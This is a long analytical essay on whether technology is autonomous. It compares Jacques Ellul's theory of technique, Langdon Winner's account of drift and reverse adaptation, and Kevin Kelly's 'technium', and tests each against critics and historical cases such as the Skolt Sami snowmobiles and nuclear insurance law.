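# Autonomous technology: Ellul, Winner and Kelly on whether humans can steer what they build

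## What it means to call technology autonomous

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology follows its own course and that people do not really direct it. Thomas Carlyle, Charles Dickens and Henry Thoreau puzzled over it in the nineteenth century, and in the twentieth it became a subject for philosophers and social scientists. Three writers developed the idea at book length. Jacques Ellul, a French law professor and sociologist, and Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, saw in it a loss of human freedom, while Kevin Kelly, an American magazine editor, saw mostly a gain.

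Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, used the phrase as a general label for every view on which technology is somehow out of human control. According to the theories he examined, technology "governs its own course, speed, and destination". People design every machine, pay for it, assemble it and switch it on, so it is hard to see what technology itself could decide. Winner conceded that the notion was "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and then spent several hundred pages examining why so many level-headed people held it.

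Winner cites several people who described technology as escaping human control. The physicist Werner Heisenberg described how nations that joined science to industry gained such an advantage that other nations had to follow, even if they had no particular inclination to do so. He thought the process had gone far beyond human control. The biologist René Dubos believed that in theory technology could not escape human control, but that in practice it was doing so. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejects the excuse, but he finds it telling that Speer's readers understood it at once.

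The word "autonomy" was used in politics and morals long before anyone applied it to machines. To be autonomous is to live under one's own laws. Immanuel Kant considered autonomy the basic condition of free will, in which the will follows moral laws that it gives itself. He contrasted it with heteronomy, in which the laws of nature rule the will from outside. Winner applies both terms to technology. The outside law for a tool would seem to be its user's will, so if technology follows no outside law, human will no longer governs it. Ellul stated the consequence: "There can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

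Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree, whereas that exchange of one freedom for the other works only if autonomy is all or nothing. A newborn wildebeest runs within a day, a human infant dies without its mother, and even adults depend on their gut bacteria. He counts a system as somewhat autonomous if it can repair, defend, maintain or improve itself, or control its own goals. For example, a drone could steer itself for hours but not repair itself, and a communication network could repair itself but not reproduce. On the economics podcast EconTalk (2010), he claimed only a "sliver of autonomy" for technology as a whole, but said it was growing.

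Most of the signs on Kelly's checklist concern how well a system runs without help, whereas Winner's definition concerns who decides where it goes. A drone can fly all night unaided, for example, while its owner still decides its destination.

Winner explains how makers could lose control of what they make by questioning three comfortable beliefs: that people know best what they themselves have made, that they firmly control it, and that it is a neutral tool, good or bad only in its use. All three are true of a hammer. But hardly anyone understands more than a fraction of the technology they live with, and most people are helpless when it breaks down. Weapons programmes, motorways and power networks seem to grow by their own momentum. Large systems also serve some ends better than others, whatever their operators intended.

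The obvious objection to calling technology autonomous is that somebody controls it and would rather not be noticed. Winner quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Melman worried that talk of runaway weapons would distract from the officials who ordered them. Winner admits that his own approach is one-sided but defends it by arguing that the more usual ways of discussing politics miss something. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Melman's point, because an outcome that ordinary citizens cannot influence may still be under somebody's control.

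### Four claims under one name

People who call technology autonomous may mean any of four things:

1. Technology shapes society.
2. Technology develops along a fixed course.
3. Nobody controls that development.
4. Technology has aims of its own.

The weak claim that technology shapes society is close to a truism. Winner points out that a device that determined nothing would be useless, because its purpose is to give a definite form to some material or activity. Once a country has arranged itself around cars, people who need to get about need a car. Winner divides the strong claim into two hypotheses, that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that technical change is the single most important source of social change. The anthropologist Leslie White openly accepted the strong claim. He pictured culture as three layers, with technology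 at the bottom, social systems resting on it, and philosophies on top. But nobody can isolate technology from climate, religion, markets and everything else that changes a society. Societies also shape their tools, so Japanese and Italian machines for the same job differ.

Even the strong form leaves open who is in control, since a government that builds a railway to transform a province is deliberately using technology to shape society. Winner's two hypotheses also don't imply that inventions had to arrive in the order they did. Technological determinism in the full sense goes further, holding both that technology develops by its own logic and that society takes its shape from the result. Winner finds an intermediate position in Karl Marx, in which each generation inherits tools and industries it never chose and has to start from there. Winner thinks "determinism" is perhaps too strong a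 word for this constraint on choice.

A development can also be out of control without being inevitable, so evidence that an outcome was unplanned does not show that it had to happen. In Heisenberg's account, each nation adopted industrial science because its rivals had. No one directed the whole process, but people decided each step, and different decisions could have led to a different outcome.

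The strangest claim is that technology has aims of its own, which Winner and Kelly take less literally than films do. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, one of Winner's examples, a defence computer takes over two superpowers and has its inventor locked up. Winner reads such stories as symbols, in which the machine's apparent life is human activity that people have put into it and no longer direct. Kelly writes that technology "wants" things, but he means that it has tendencies, and he says he does not believe that technology as a whole is conscious. His most vivid example is PR2, a research robot that went looking for a wall socket when its batteries ran low. Its programmers had told it to look for power, and it chose only the route itself. This is evidence that people can hand a goal over to a machine, but not that technology at large has goals nobody gave it.

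In a review of Kelly's *What Technology Wants*, also titled "What Technology Wants", Joseph Reagle complained that Kelly barely engages with decades of earlier argument, and that the book raises questions of determinism and teleonomy (goal-directed behaviour without a conscious purpose) without identifying them as such. Naming them would have helped readers keep the two questions separate, since examples of self-steering machines don't show whether history could have gone differently.

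### Feenberg's two questions

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2003) sorted theories of technology more simply in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to Japanese undergraduates. He asked whether each theory treats technology as neutral or as carrying values, and whether it treats technology as autonomous or as under human control. Technology is autonomous in his sense if people don't decide the next step in its development, even though they still make the machines.

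| | Technology is autonomous | People control technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology is neutral** | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| **Technology carries values** | Substantivism | Critical theory |

Instrumentalism is the everyday view behind the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Determinists agree that technology is neutral, in that it serves needs all humans share, but they think it advances by its own laws and society has to adapt. Feenberg puts Marx and the postwar modernization theorists in this group, and remarks that determinists are usually optimists.

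Substantivists think that adopting modern technology is less like spending money, which can serve almost any way of life, than like converting to a religion, which is itself a way of life. On this view, a society that adopts modern technology commits itself to efficiency and power, and its older values will not last. Feenberg, whose own position is critical theory, accepts that technology carries values but argues that different designs carry different ones, and that a democratic public could choose among them. He points out that people once thought the economy was beyond democratic control too. He also admits that this hope is problematic, since voters already struggle to choose good politicians.

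Feenberg uses Japan as a test case. In the late nineteenth century, the Meiji government took an instrumentalist approach, importing Western machinery to serve Eastern goals, but the machinery soon seemed to erode those goals. Feenberg says it is still disputed whether Japan nevertheless kept something distinctive, so the test is inconclusive.

### The three authors and where they stand

Ellul (1912–1994) grew up poor in Bordeaux. He read Marx's *Capital* as a law student, when his father had been out of work for long periods, and converted to Christianity in 1932. According to *Technique and Control*, a study of his sociology, he tried to hold on to both Marx and Christianity for the rest of his life. The Vichy government dismissed him from his university post in 1940, and he farmed sheep and potatoes and joined the Resistance. After the war he watched de Gaulle bring back the old parties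 and concluded that political action could not change society, though he later worked with delinquent teenagers and campaigned against the spread of nuclear plants. He thought capitalist and Soviet economies both pursued industrial growth regardless of the consequences, and decided that something other than capitalism was driving them. He called it technique, the totality of rational methods aimed at efficiency in every field, of which machines are only a part. His main book on it, *La Technique*, was published in 1954 and appeared in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964.

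Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, names Ellul as a major substantive theorist. *In and Out of Control*, a paper on Ellul's theory of technical autonomy, agrees but distinguishes him from the best-known substantivist, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger traced technology's power to a mistaken attitude to Being that had developed over centuries, whereas Ellul traced it to conditions in modern societies, which critics can at least check.

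Winner came to the subject as a student at Berkeley in the 1960s. In December 1964 he heard a speaker on the steps of Sproul Hall tell students to put their bodies on the gears of an odious machine, a metaphor that included the university. He published *Autonomous Technology* in 1977. Winner calls technological neutrality a myth, which puts him in the bottom row of the table, but he does not fit neatly into either column. He investigates autonomy as a symptom rather than declaring it a fact, as Ellul does, and he suggests alternatives, such as running television without national, corporate-owned networks. He mostly shares Ellul's diagnosis, but his hopes are closer to Feenberg's. Later scholars moved further in that direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes a shift, after the founding generation, from a negative view of technology to a more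 neutral one.

Kelly, born in 1952, left university after a year and spent most of the 1970s photographing remote parts of Asia. His *Biography* then lists several roles at the centre of American computing culture: editor of the *Whole Earth Review* from 1984 to 1990, board member of the WELL, an early online community, and founding executive editor of *Wired*. He published *Out of Control* in 1994 and *What Technology Wants* in 2010. The later book is built around the "technium", his word for the whole interconnected system of tools, ideas, laws and institutions, including its tendency to produce more of itself. He had already used the word as the name of a blog in 2005.

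Kelly's optimism would suggest that he belongs in Feenberg's determinist category, except that he does not think technology is neutral. In a passage quoted in Reagle's review, he writes that the technium expands "life's fundamental goodness". This puts him in the same category as Ellul but with the opposite verdict on technology, a combination that Feenberg's lecture does not include. Reviewers also disagreed about whether Kelly thinks technology is autonomous. *Technophilia's Big Tent*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes him as rejecting submission to inexorable trends and wanting better choices. Evgeny Morozov's *A Severe Maverick Complex*, in The New Republic, describes him as a conservative who wants people to leave the technium alone, and adds that earlier European thinkers had described the same autonomy and been terrified by it. Kelly's own statements support both readings,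 since he says that people should sometimes surrender to technology's lead and sometimes bend its course.

In the 1990s, a book could carry "out of control" on its cover as a recommendation, largely because of computer networks. A network split an e-mail into pieces and sent them by whatever routes the traffic allowed, with no central plan. Programmers had begun to breed software by mutation and selection when it was too hard to write by hand. Feenberg notes that skilled users created e-mail, which was not part of the original plans for the Internet. People who had watched useful things appear this way, and had made friends online in the process, could easily take "nobody is in control" as a promise.

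### Four powers of steering

Steering a technology can mean deciding whether people build it, when, in what form, or for whose purposes. A society can have one of these four powers without the others, so it is more useful to separate them than to treat human control as a single thing that people either have or lack, as Feenberg's table does by giving it one column.

A town that keeps out a nuclear plant decides *whether* the technology will be used, but only at one site. Winner's alternative television networks would change the *form* of television, and probably whom it served, but not whether it existed. Timing can also decide a technology's form. In The New Republic, Morozov gives the example of the Dvorak keyboard, which by his account was faster and less error-prone than QWERTY but reached the market later, when many organizations had already trained their staff on QWERTY and feared the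 cost of retraining them. Even when everything else goes to plan, people can use a technology for purposes its makers did not intend. Kenyans used mobile phones to send money, but corrupt policemen also used them to take bribes that investigators found harder to trace.

Each power also belongs to particular people. If Melman was right about the Pentagon, a few officials could hold all four powers over a new weapon while the taxpayers who funded it had none.

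## Ellul's case: methods are chosen for efficiency and people adapt to them

Ellul would have doubted that even Melman's Pentagon officials were free to choose. In his account, they buy whichever weapon performs best, just as firms, hospitals and schools adopt the best-performing methods, and these sensible decisions together produce a society that nobody chose. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964) traces this pattern through the economy, the state, medicine, propaganda and even sport. The French original had attracted little attention until Aldous Huxley recommended it to an American research centre in 1961.

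### More than machines

The rational methods that make up technique are the most efficient ones only for a given stage of development, so the search for better ones never ends. A machine is the purest example of technique because its parts serve only the result, but a filing system or a training course for salesmen also counts. A baker who kneads by feel has a skill, but her kneading becomes technique if somebody times her, compares a few variations and writes down the fastest as the rule for every bakery in the chain.

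*The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter of *Technique and Control*, lists three fields besides machinery in which Ellul saw technique expanding. Economic technique runs from the organization of labour to national planning. The technique of organization covers offices, courts and armies. Ellul thought an army's power depended at least as much on getting food and ammunition to the troops on time as on its weapons. Human technique includes medicine, teaching, advertising and propaganda, which treat a person as the thing to be improved.

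Ellul ranked machines second to organizational techniques in historical importance, because most of those techniques came before machinery was widespread. He found that writers on law from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century digressed into alchemy or medicine and made no effort to find the best method of doing anything. He attributed the change after about 1750 to a long accumulation of technical experience, a growing population, an economy both stable and flexible, and the weakening of church, guild and family. Enclosure, in which landowners fenced off land that villagers had shared, drove many peasants into the cities. Cut off from their old communities, they had little protection against the market and the state.

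### The characteristics of modern technique

Older societies had techniques too, but they kept them to limited areas such as farming and war, and often judged them by standards other than efficiency. Ellul thought modern technique differed in kind.

He used the term *automatism* to mean that once somebody has measured the results of different methods, there is no real choice left between them, just as nobody has a personal opinion on whether four is greater than three. One of his examples is surgery. He thought that when surgeons learn to perform an operation that used to be impossible, nobody really chooses whether they will perform it. But patients do turn operations down, which suggests that measured results determine such choices less than he supposed.

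*Self-augmentation* means that technique grows through many small improvements, made by people who mostly never meet. The first of Ellul's two laws about it is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, compare this to a ratchet, because once a country has rebuilt its housing, factories and courtship around the car, giving up the car means rebuilding all of them again. They acknowledge that Japan's rulers suppressed firearms while the country was isolated, but it went back to making guns in the nineteenth century when foreign powers seemed to threaten it.

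Ellul's second law is that technical progress tends to grow geometrically, by multiplication instead of addition, because techniques combine with one another. A stock of *n* techniques contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten techniques give 45 pairs and twenty give 190. But the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the stock, which is slower than geometric growth. Geometric growth requires useful combinations to keep joining the stock in proportion to its size, and we can't tell from the number of possible pairs how many will be useful.

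Ellul's next characteristic is *unity*, which he called monism. He argued that all techniques form a whole and that people cannot keep the good uses and drop the bad ones. In his example, a police force that wants to be sure of catching criminals has to be able to watch everybody, including innocent people, whatever the police intend. A closely related characteristic is the *linking* of techniques, in which each one creates a need for the next. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work so fast that they ran short of yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright's power loom used up the surplus.

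*Universalism* means that technique spreads both to every country and into every part of life. Cinema is an example of the second. Ellul describes a man who comes home from a hygienic workplace, his nerves tired instead of his muscles, and goes to see a film so that he can be a hero for an hour or two. Ellul says that propaganda technique is deliberate but that amusement technique is "spontaneous and nondeliberate". This is hard to reconcile with his own definition of technique, which requires methods that people have arrived at by reasoning.

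*Autonomy* comes last in his list. "External necessities no longer determine technique," he wrote, in a passage that Hanks and Hanks quote. The medieval church judged methods by religious criteria and could condemn one that worked. In a technical society, people treat success as enough to justify a method and see a moral objection as a private feeling. Ellul did not think moral philosophy could take over the church's role, because ethical systems disagree, depend on individual conscience, and are too subjective for technicians to work with.

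### How the choices add up

Robert Merton, the American sociologist who wrote the foreword to *The Technological Society*, thought Ellul's essential point was that technique has these effects without a plan, and that "no one wills it". The textile trade shows how that could happen:

1. One mill owner installs a loom that weaves more cloth per hour for the same wages.
2. Rivals can easily measure the gain, so they buy the loom too. Those who refuse have to charge more for their cloth, and they lose their customers.
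3. Spinners, dyers and shippers change their own methods to keep up with the mills.
4. Families move to where the work is, and before long nobody can support a household by weaving at home.

Everyone in this sequence has a good reason for what they do, but nobody chose to create an industrial town. People also have fewer options as the sequence goes on. In a modern example from Hanks and Hanks, a subway no longer makes sense once people live in scattered single-family houses, far from shops and work. Governments are under the same pressure. In Merton's summary, a democracy that declines to use centralized control and propaganda falls behind the dictatorships that do.

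People then have to adapt to the system. *The Technological System*, a chapter of *Technique and Control* that shares its title with Ellul's later book, describes his account of assembly-line workers, who carry out decisions made by the front office and do best if their minds are elsewhere. Ellul expected this adaptation to become less haphazard as psychologists and managers learned to design it. When such workers told researchers they were satisfied, he interpreted this as numbness, though he admitted that this might not apply to all of them. But if complaints show that the work is inhuman and contentment shows that workers have gone numb, nothing a worker says could count against his view.

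### From a society to a system

In *The Technological System*, first published in French in 1977, Ellul (1980) thought his earlier book had described a stage that was now over. Technology had been the main influence on society, and now it had become a system, in which people could hardly change one part without changing others.

Ellul borrowed an illustration from Georges Seurat, a French writer on technology transfer. In an old factory, each workshop held a family of similar machines, and stocks of material between workshops kept a breakdown in one from spreading to the others. Later machines were larger. Each produced twice as much as an old one and cost less than two, so it became worthwhile to have a single huge machine for each stage. Material now flowed through without stopping, with no stocks to absorb a fault. Such a factory needs computers because it cannot run unless information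 about every stage reaches the others quickly.

Ellul thought computers were doing the same for society as a whole. Railways, telephones, airlines, power grids and armies had each grown large separately. They began to work together as one system once computers could pass information among them, and nobody had to plan it.

Ellul treats the comparison of Seurat's factory to a body with a brain as only a simile, and says that the structure "is not alive in any way". The factory still needs trained, attentive people who will not strike or sabotage it, because a stoppage would do so much damage. He mentions this as a requirement of the system, but it also means that the people in the control room have more power to stop the factory than the old workshop hands did.

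A system this extensive is also an environment. People have to know their way around technology, as they once had to know how to tell a mushroom from a toadstool. Ellul's complaint does not depend on technology working badly. His best example is Stockholm, which planners had rebuilt with good public transport and the right amount of green space. He found it agreeable but sensed anxiety there, as though people were asking what comes after paradise. He said he could not tell whether this was ordinary human dissatisfaction or the difficulty of adjusting to a wholly technical place.

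Ellul thought that the technological system as a whole lacked feedback, in which the result of a process goes back and changes the process. An automatic pilot has feedback because the aircraft's drift off course triggers the correction. When a technological process causes harm, engineers usually add another device to deal with the harm, and the process carries on as before. Computers can collect reports from everywhere to help correct a process, but they would miss whatever is left out of the figures they work from. Ellul had already complained that technicians leave out whatever they cannot treat mathematically.

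### Why more technique does not help

Ellul thought technicians assume that a technical problem demands a technical solution, and he discusses two kinds that they propose. One is to build new instruments that stand between people and their technical surroundings and make up for human weakness. His main example was the "thinking machines" of the 1950s. He called these instruments "techniques of the second degree". They help people cope with the technical environment by adding to it, and people then depend on the additions too. Hanks and Hanks give the example of power stations, whose emissions caused acid rain, which led to smokestack scrubbers and a market in emission permits. They add that Ellul called many such difficulties "fake problems" because they take up attention that might have gone to the technical order itself.

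The other proposal is to give technology a purpose again. Ellul agreed that it had lost its purpose. Even comfort no longer seemed to be the goal, since atomic scientists were living in the desert at Los Alamos and would-be astronauts in miserable training camps. But he thought that philosophers who called for a new humanism had no influence on technical development, and that technicians would look for the purpose by their own methods. They would measure human needs, and for their calculations to work they would have to leave out everything about people that cannot be measured, so they would end up with a goal that suits the means.

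As an example of where this led, he cited predictions for the year 2000 by American and Russian scientists, published in a French weekly in 1960. All food would be synthetic, trips to the moon would be commonplace, machines would send knowledge straight into the nervous system, and governments would forbid natural reproduction. Ellul stressed that the forecasters included Nobel laureates and were indisputably qualified. None of those four things had happened by 2000. Ellul reported the forecasts with some horror and did not make them himself, but it matters for his argument that such eminent technicians were wrong on several points about what was coming.

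### Whether Ellul was a fatalist

Ellul opens his last chapter by calling it "vanity to pretend" that technology "can be checked or guided", so it is understandable that readers thought him a fatalist, though he denied it. In a foreword to the American edition, he presented the book as a conditional forecast that the pressures he describes will become inevitable if people give up their responsibility for values and aim only to adapt and succeed. He named three things that could upset the forecast: a general war, enough people seeing the threat and deciding to assert their freedom, or God intervening, which as a Christian he meant literally.

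Matlack (2014) also defends Ellul in *Confronting the Technological Society*, an essay in The New Atlantis. He calls the label of doomsayer "unjust and superficial" and says that Ellul's apparent pessimism looks different beside his other writings and his religious commitments. This is a persuasive description of Ellul himself, who campaigned against nuclear plants, but a weaker defence of the book, because its foreword and last chapter remain hard to reconcile. On the most charitable reading, Ellul thought that nobody could guide technique from inside, by technical means, but that people could still refuse to treat it as sacred.

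Ellul thought freedom meant recognizing what constrains you and then overcoming it, whereas Kelly thinks it grows with the number of options. Ellul therefore recommended that people first become aware of their constraints. He similarly thought that people who believe they are immune to propaganda are the least able to resist it. He also wanted people to destroy the myth that technology will save them, and to use their devices with some detachment.

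In his later writing, Ellul proposed an ethics of non-power, which asks people to choose, at least sometimes, not to do things they can do. This differs from weakness, since only someone who has a power can renounce it. A researcher practises non-power, for example, by choosing not to carry out an experiment they could do. If enough people did this together, they would achieve relinquishment, a society's deliberate decision not to build or use a technology.

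Ellul's own theory implies that those who refuse a more efficient method will lose to those who adopt it. A mill owner who gives up the faster loom goes bankrupt, while other mills keep using it. Ellul based non-power on the example of Jesus and did not promise that it would succeed. It makes more sense for an individual, who can often live decently without the latest method, than for a firm or an army that has to compete with rivals. Ellul therefore offers advice on how to live in a technical society but rather little on how to change it.

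### Is the claim about efficiency circular?

Ellul says that the most efficient method prevails. If the only way to tell which method was most efficient is to see which one prevailed, the claim is true of any history and so explains nothing.

To avoid this, somebody has to define efficiency separately. Hanks and Hanks define it as output with respect to some goal, so a method is more efficient if it achieves the same result with less labour, material, energy or time. That is a proper definition, but people still have to choose the goal and decide which costs count, because efficiency cannot supply either. A method that saves time but wastes fuel, for example, can be efficient or wasteful depending on which of the two they count.

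Hanks and Hanks's own discussion of nuclear power shows how important that decision can be. In 1957 the United States Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident. They say full insurance would have made nuclear power prohibitively expensive. So whether a nuclear plant was an efficient way for a company to make electricity depended partly on the legislators' decision about who would bear the cost of an accident, which the reactor's design could not settle. Hanks and Hanks use the case to show how large technologies override social resistance, but it is at least as strong as evidence against automatism.

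Inferior methods also survive, as the QWERTY keyboard did by Morozov's account, and plenty of technically ambitious products fail. Hanks and Hanks mention quadraphonic sound and the Apple Newton, an early handheld computer. They reply that Ellul is not claiming that every step increases efficiency. They read him as saying that efficiency is the central value of a technological society, and that people pursue and justify new methods in its name, whether or not those methods are more efficient.

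With this reply, Ellul's claim is no longer circular, because one can check how people justify their decisions without knowing which method won. A historian could, for example, compare the arguments in hospital board minutes from 1850 and 1950. But the claim is now about what people value, or say they value, and values can change without any change in machinery. It also no longer implies that the best method is chosen automatically, since a manager can call almost any decision efficient after making it.

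Automatism holds up best where everybody already agrees on one measure, such as yarn per hour, and failure has quick consequences, as in a competitive trade. There one can predict which method will win, so the claim can be tested, and it often holds. It is much weaker in education or medicine, where people disagree about what a good result is. Ellul most wanted to include these fields when he widened technique beyond machines.

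### Does it follow that nobody is in control?

The industrial town need not have been inevitable, even if nobody chose it, and the same is true of Heisenberg's race between nations. Owners who cannot afford to shorten the working day on their own can do so if a law binds all their competitors too, and working days did get shorter under pressure from unions and reformers.

Some of the people involved also have far more influence than others. The chapter on *The Technological System* in *Technique and Control* criticizes Ellul for understating the role of business and government in driving innovation. The American military paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and the Defense Department later funded the network that became the Internet. Ellul himself says in his history that factory owners favoured technique because it brought them wealth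 and that the state favoured it because it brought power. Winner faced the same objection from Melman.

Hanks and Hanks answer that these people control only fragments. An engineer understands one part of the system and a minister another, and the state has to work within what the existing systems allow. They raise the American environmental movement as a possible counterexample, since it won an Environmental Protection Agency and laws on clean air and water. They reply that the larger tendency is fixed even though individual outcomes are open. The personal computer industry, for example, need not have grown up around San Jose.

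The location of an industry is easy to concede, however. The clean-air laws changed what factories were allowed to do, which is closer to what Ellul said could not happen. He could describe the regulators' instruments and permits as more technique, and in his sense of the word they are. But if every successful correction counts as an extension of technique, no correction can be evidence of control, and the theory no longer bears on whether people can get what they want.

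Emissions trading also bears on Ellul's point about feedback. A scrubber treats the smoke, as he would expect, but a permit puts a price on each ton of pollution, which gives the owner a reason to burn cleaner coal. That is feedback, because the harm now affects the process that causes it. Ellul could answer that legislators created this feedback and the technology did not correct itself. That seems right, but it leaves him with the narrower claim that technology does not correct itself and people have to correct it. People often fail to do so, but that does not mean they can't.

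Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, heard a version of the argument at a conference that discussed one of Ellul's essays. Matlack reports that Ong agreed with much of it but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Ellul does invite the complaint when he writes, for example, in *The Technological System* that technology "maps its own route". But the mechanism he describes doesn't require technology to have a will of its own. It requires only that many people copy what works.

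The philosopher David Roden builds on that in *In and Out of Control*. He argues that Ellul's claim that efficiency is the essence of technique conflicts with Ellul's account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. For techniques to spread by themselves, people must be able to copy them between settings. But a method that people can reuse anywhere is not tied to its original purpose, so no single standard of efficiency can define it. Roden borrows here from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who argued that people can repeat a piece of writing in contexts its author never imagined, where it may mean something else.

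Roden therefore drops the idea that technique has an essence but keeps the idea that techniques are copied. His revised theory is more plausible than Ellul's because it assumes much less. It still allows that technical change may drive further change and escape everyone's control, but it no longer implies that the process favours any particular values. For example, by 1500 every major European city had at least one print shop, though no authority had planned this. The shops printed official documents for the state, propaganda for the church and seditious pamphlets for radicals. Printing spread without anyone controlling it, as Ellul would expect, but it did not make its users want the same things.

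Ellul would probably have found Roden's version a poor substitute for his own. He feared that efficiency would crowd out every other value, and Roden's version gives no reason to expect that in general. It may still happen in particular places, such as a trade in which firms compete on price alone, but then the explanation is how people have organized the trade.

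## Winner's case: people lose control of the systems they build

Unlike Ellul, Winner treats the idea of autonomous technology as a symptom to be explained, and he compares it with the word "soul". People who do not believe in souls can still take the word as a name for something about human beings that science has yet to explain. He suggests that talk of autonomous technology similarly stands in for what people do not fully understand about the complicated systems they deal with every day.

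Winner's diagnosis has four parts: drift, the technological imperative, reverse adaptation, and a loss of agency through complexity. None of them requires a machine with a will of its own. He says people still steer technology, but their relationship to it is not the one most people assume.

### Drift

In the 1960s the Skolt Sami, reindeer herders at Sevettijärvi in northern Finland, replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles. Winner takes the story from a study by Pertti Pelto. A schoolteacher brought in the first machine for fishing trips. Herders found that snowmobiles let them do the annual roundup in one go, so they stopped staying close to their animals through the winter, and the tame reindeer went wild. After that, herders needed a fleet of snowmobiles to catch them. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases exhausted pregnant females. Many families could not afford to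 buy and maintain the machines, so they sold their animals and became wage labourers or went without work, which the Skolts had never known. A society of near equals quickly became unequal.

The Skolts had a good reason to adopt the snowmobile, but they didn't choose the changes that followed and adapted to each one as it came. Winner calls this technological drift, in which many technologies, each adopted for a narrow purpose, combine to produce results that nobody expected or decided on.

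People have known since ancient times that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act, and Winner quotes a warning to that effect from Solon of Athens. He finds it peculiar to modern societies that they seldom try to prevent even the consequences they could foresee. Planners could have predicted, for example, that cities would get louder, and could have limited the noise before it harmed people's health. Unintended consequences, he says, are "not not intended", because nothing in the original plan aimed at preventing them. People even count on surprises, hoping a new machine will turn out to be useful in ways no one has thought of. They call this progress and put up with the bad surprises that come with it. Winner calls the result a "voluntary determinism".

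That is a weaker loss of control than the name suggests, since a society that fails to look ahead could start doing so. Winner's answer is that people usually find out too late. American political scientists of his day described politics as bargaining among groups that know their own interests and organize to defend them. But the Skolts who lost their herds had no reason to organize until the herds were gone. Some scholars proposed more research into the effects of new technologies, and new groups to argue against those technologies. Winner was doubtful, and noticed that a National Academy of Sciences report on the subject repeatedly denied any aim of restraining technology. His complaint about timid reformers is fair, but it doesn't show that an early warning would have been useless to the Skolts.

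### The technological imperative

Winner argues that new techniques create needs that did not exist before. There was no shortage of hearts, for example, until surgeons could transplant them. A technology also works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it, and Winner calls this requirement the technological imperative. Cars need factories, mechanics, fuel and roads. People who choose a technology to get a result must also supply what it needs, or they will get no result or the wrong one.

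The demand gains moral force when people cannot do without what the technology provides. Once a country relies on electricity for most of its daily life, anyone who opposes a new power station looks foolish or malicious. Winner compares having a technology to having a child, because one decision commits people to a long series of others they could not have listed beforehand.

Unlike drift, which follows the adoption of a technology, an imperative can take effect before the technology arrives. Governments that wanted to industrialize studied countries that had already done so to work out which institutions and habits modern industry would need. Modernization theorists such as W. W. Rostow told them that close family ties would have to give way, in part, to impersonal systems in which people are judged by how well they do specialized jobs.

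Winner admits that any important decision, technological or not, commits people to further decisions. These commitments are also only as firm as the goal behind them. He writes that people who have chosen electricity must build as many power plants as the need requires, but the need depends on prices and on how many appliances people buy. Engineers can say how many plants a given demand will take, but the demand itself isn't fixed, and the companies that own the plants would naturally like it to be large.

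### Reverse adaptation

In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have, whereas we usually assume that they choose an end first and then look for the means. Winner's best small example is the American college entrance examination. Computers could score multiple-choice answers but not essays, so the examiners left writing out of the basic tests. Students and teachers concentrated on what the tests covered, and so a way of measuring education began to determine its purpose. Teachers warned that schools would stop valuing writing unless the examiners tested it.

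Winner finds the same reversal in large organizations and lists five patterns. He describes them as things "the system" does, but explains that he means large combinations of people and equipment, in which the people think and act as usual.

| What the organization comes to control | Examples from Winner |
|---|---|
| Its markets | Large manufacturers take over their suppliers, use their size to set prices, or sign long contracts in advance. |
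| Its regulators | Railways, oil companies and utilities gained control of the agencies that were supposed to regulate them. |
| Its mission | After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle and colonies on asteroids, always with the argument that the country must keep the aerospace team together. |
| The public's needs | Manufacturers use advertising to make people want whatever their factories are best able to produce. |
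| The public's sense of crisis | When support for new weapons weakens, the Defense Department produces intelligence of a "gap" in exactly that area. |

An organization can use several of these methods at once. Power companies, for example, spent millions advertising luxury appliances while warning the public about an energy crisis.

Melman, who blamed officials rather than weapons, could accept every row of this table and still deny that it has much to do with technology. He could argue that managers lobby, advertise and exaggerate to protect their jobs and profits. Winner replies that it makes little difference who the managers are, because anyone who took over the same systems would have to do much the same things to keep them running.

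His main evidence is Lenin. In *State and Revolution*, written just before the Bolsheviks took power, Lenin looked forward to a society in which everyone would take part in governing. In the same book he agreed with Friedrich Engels that factories, railways and ships need subordination. In 1918 he wanted Soviet Russia to adopt the Taylor system, an American method of analysing workers' movements and cutting the wasted ones, though he also called it a refined form of brutality. Winner concludes that large-scale industry suited the revolution's aim of economic growth but worked against its aim of equality. But he also points out that a new socialist government has enemies to fight and an economy to secure. Those pressures might have produced strict discipline with almost any machinery.

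Winner proposes testing his theory by working out how much of the US federal budget, or of a consumer's dollar, goes to ends that people chose independently and how much goes to ends that suit existing systems. He did not run this test, and he says that the five patterns are not universal. His list is therefore good evidence that reverse adaptation happens, but not of how often it happens.

### Nobody understands the whole

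Winner argues that people are becoming more ignorant, in the sense that total knowledge grows much faster than any one person's share of it. Specialists depend on other specialists, and everyone has to take most of their surroundings on faith. Computers add to the problem by hiding the steps of a process. Clerks once handled each stage of a travel reservation on paper, but now the reservation passes through circuits that nobody sees.

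The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that societies could manage well without anyone understanding the whole. If officials change policy only in small steps, and every important interest has some agency to look after it, the parts will adjust to one another, much as buyers and sellers do in Adam Smith's market. Winner replies that modern cities are the product of many sensible improvements of this kind, which have brought as many problems as benefits. Lindblom himself accepted that a society can absorb certain changes only if they come slowly, so his argument is least reassuring about technologies that people adopt quickly.

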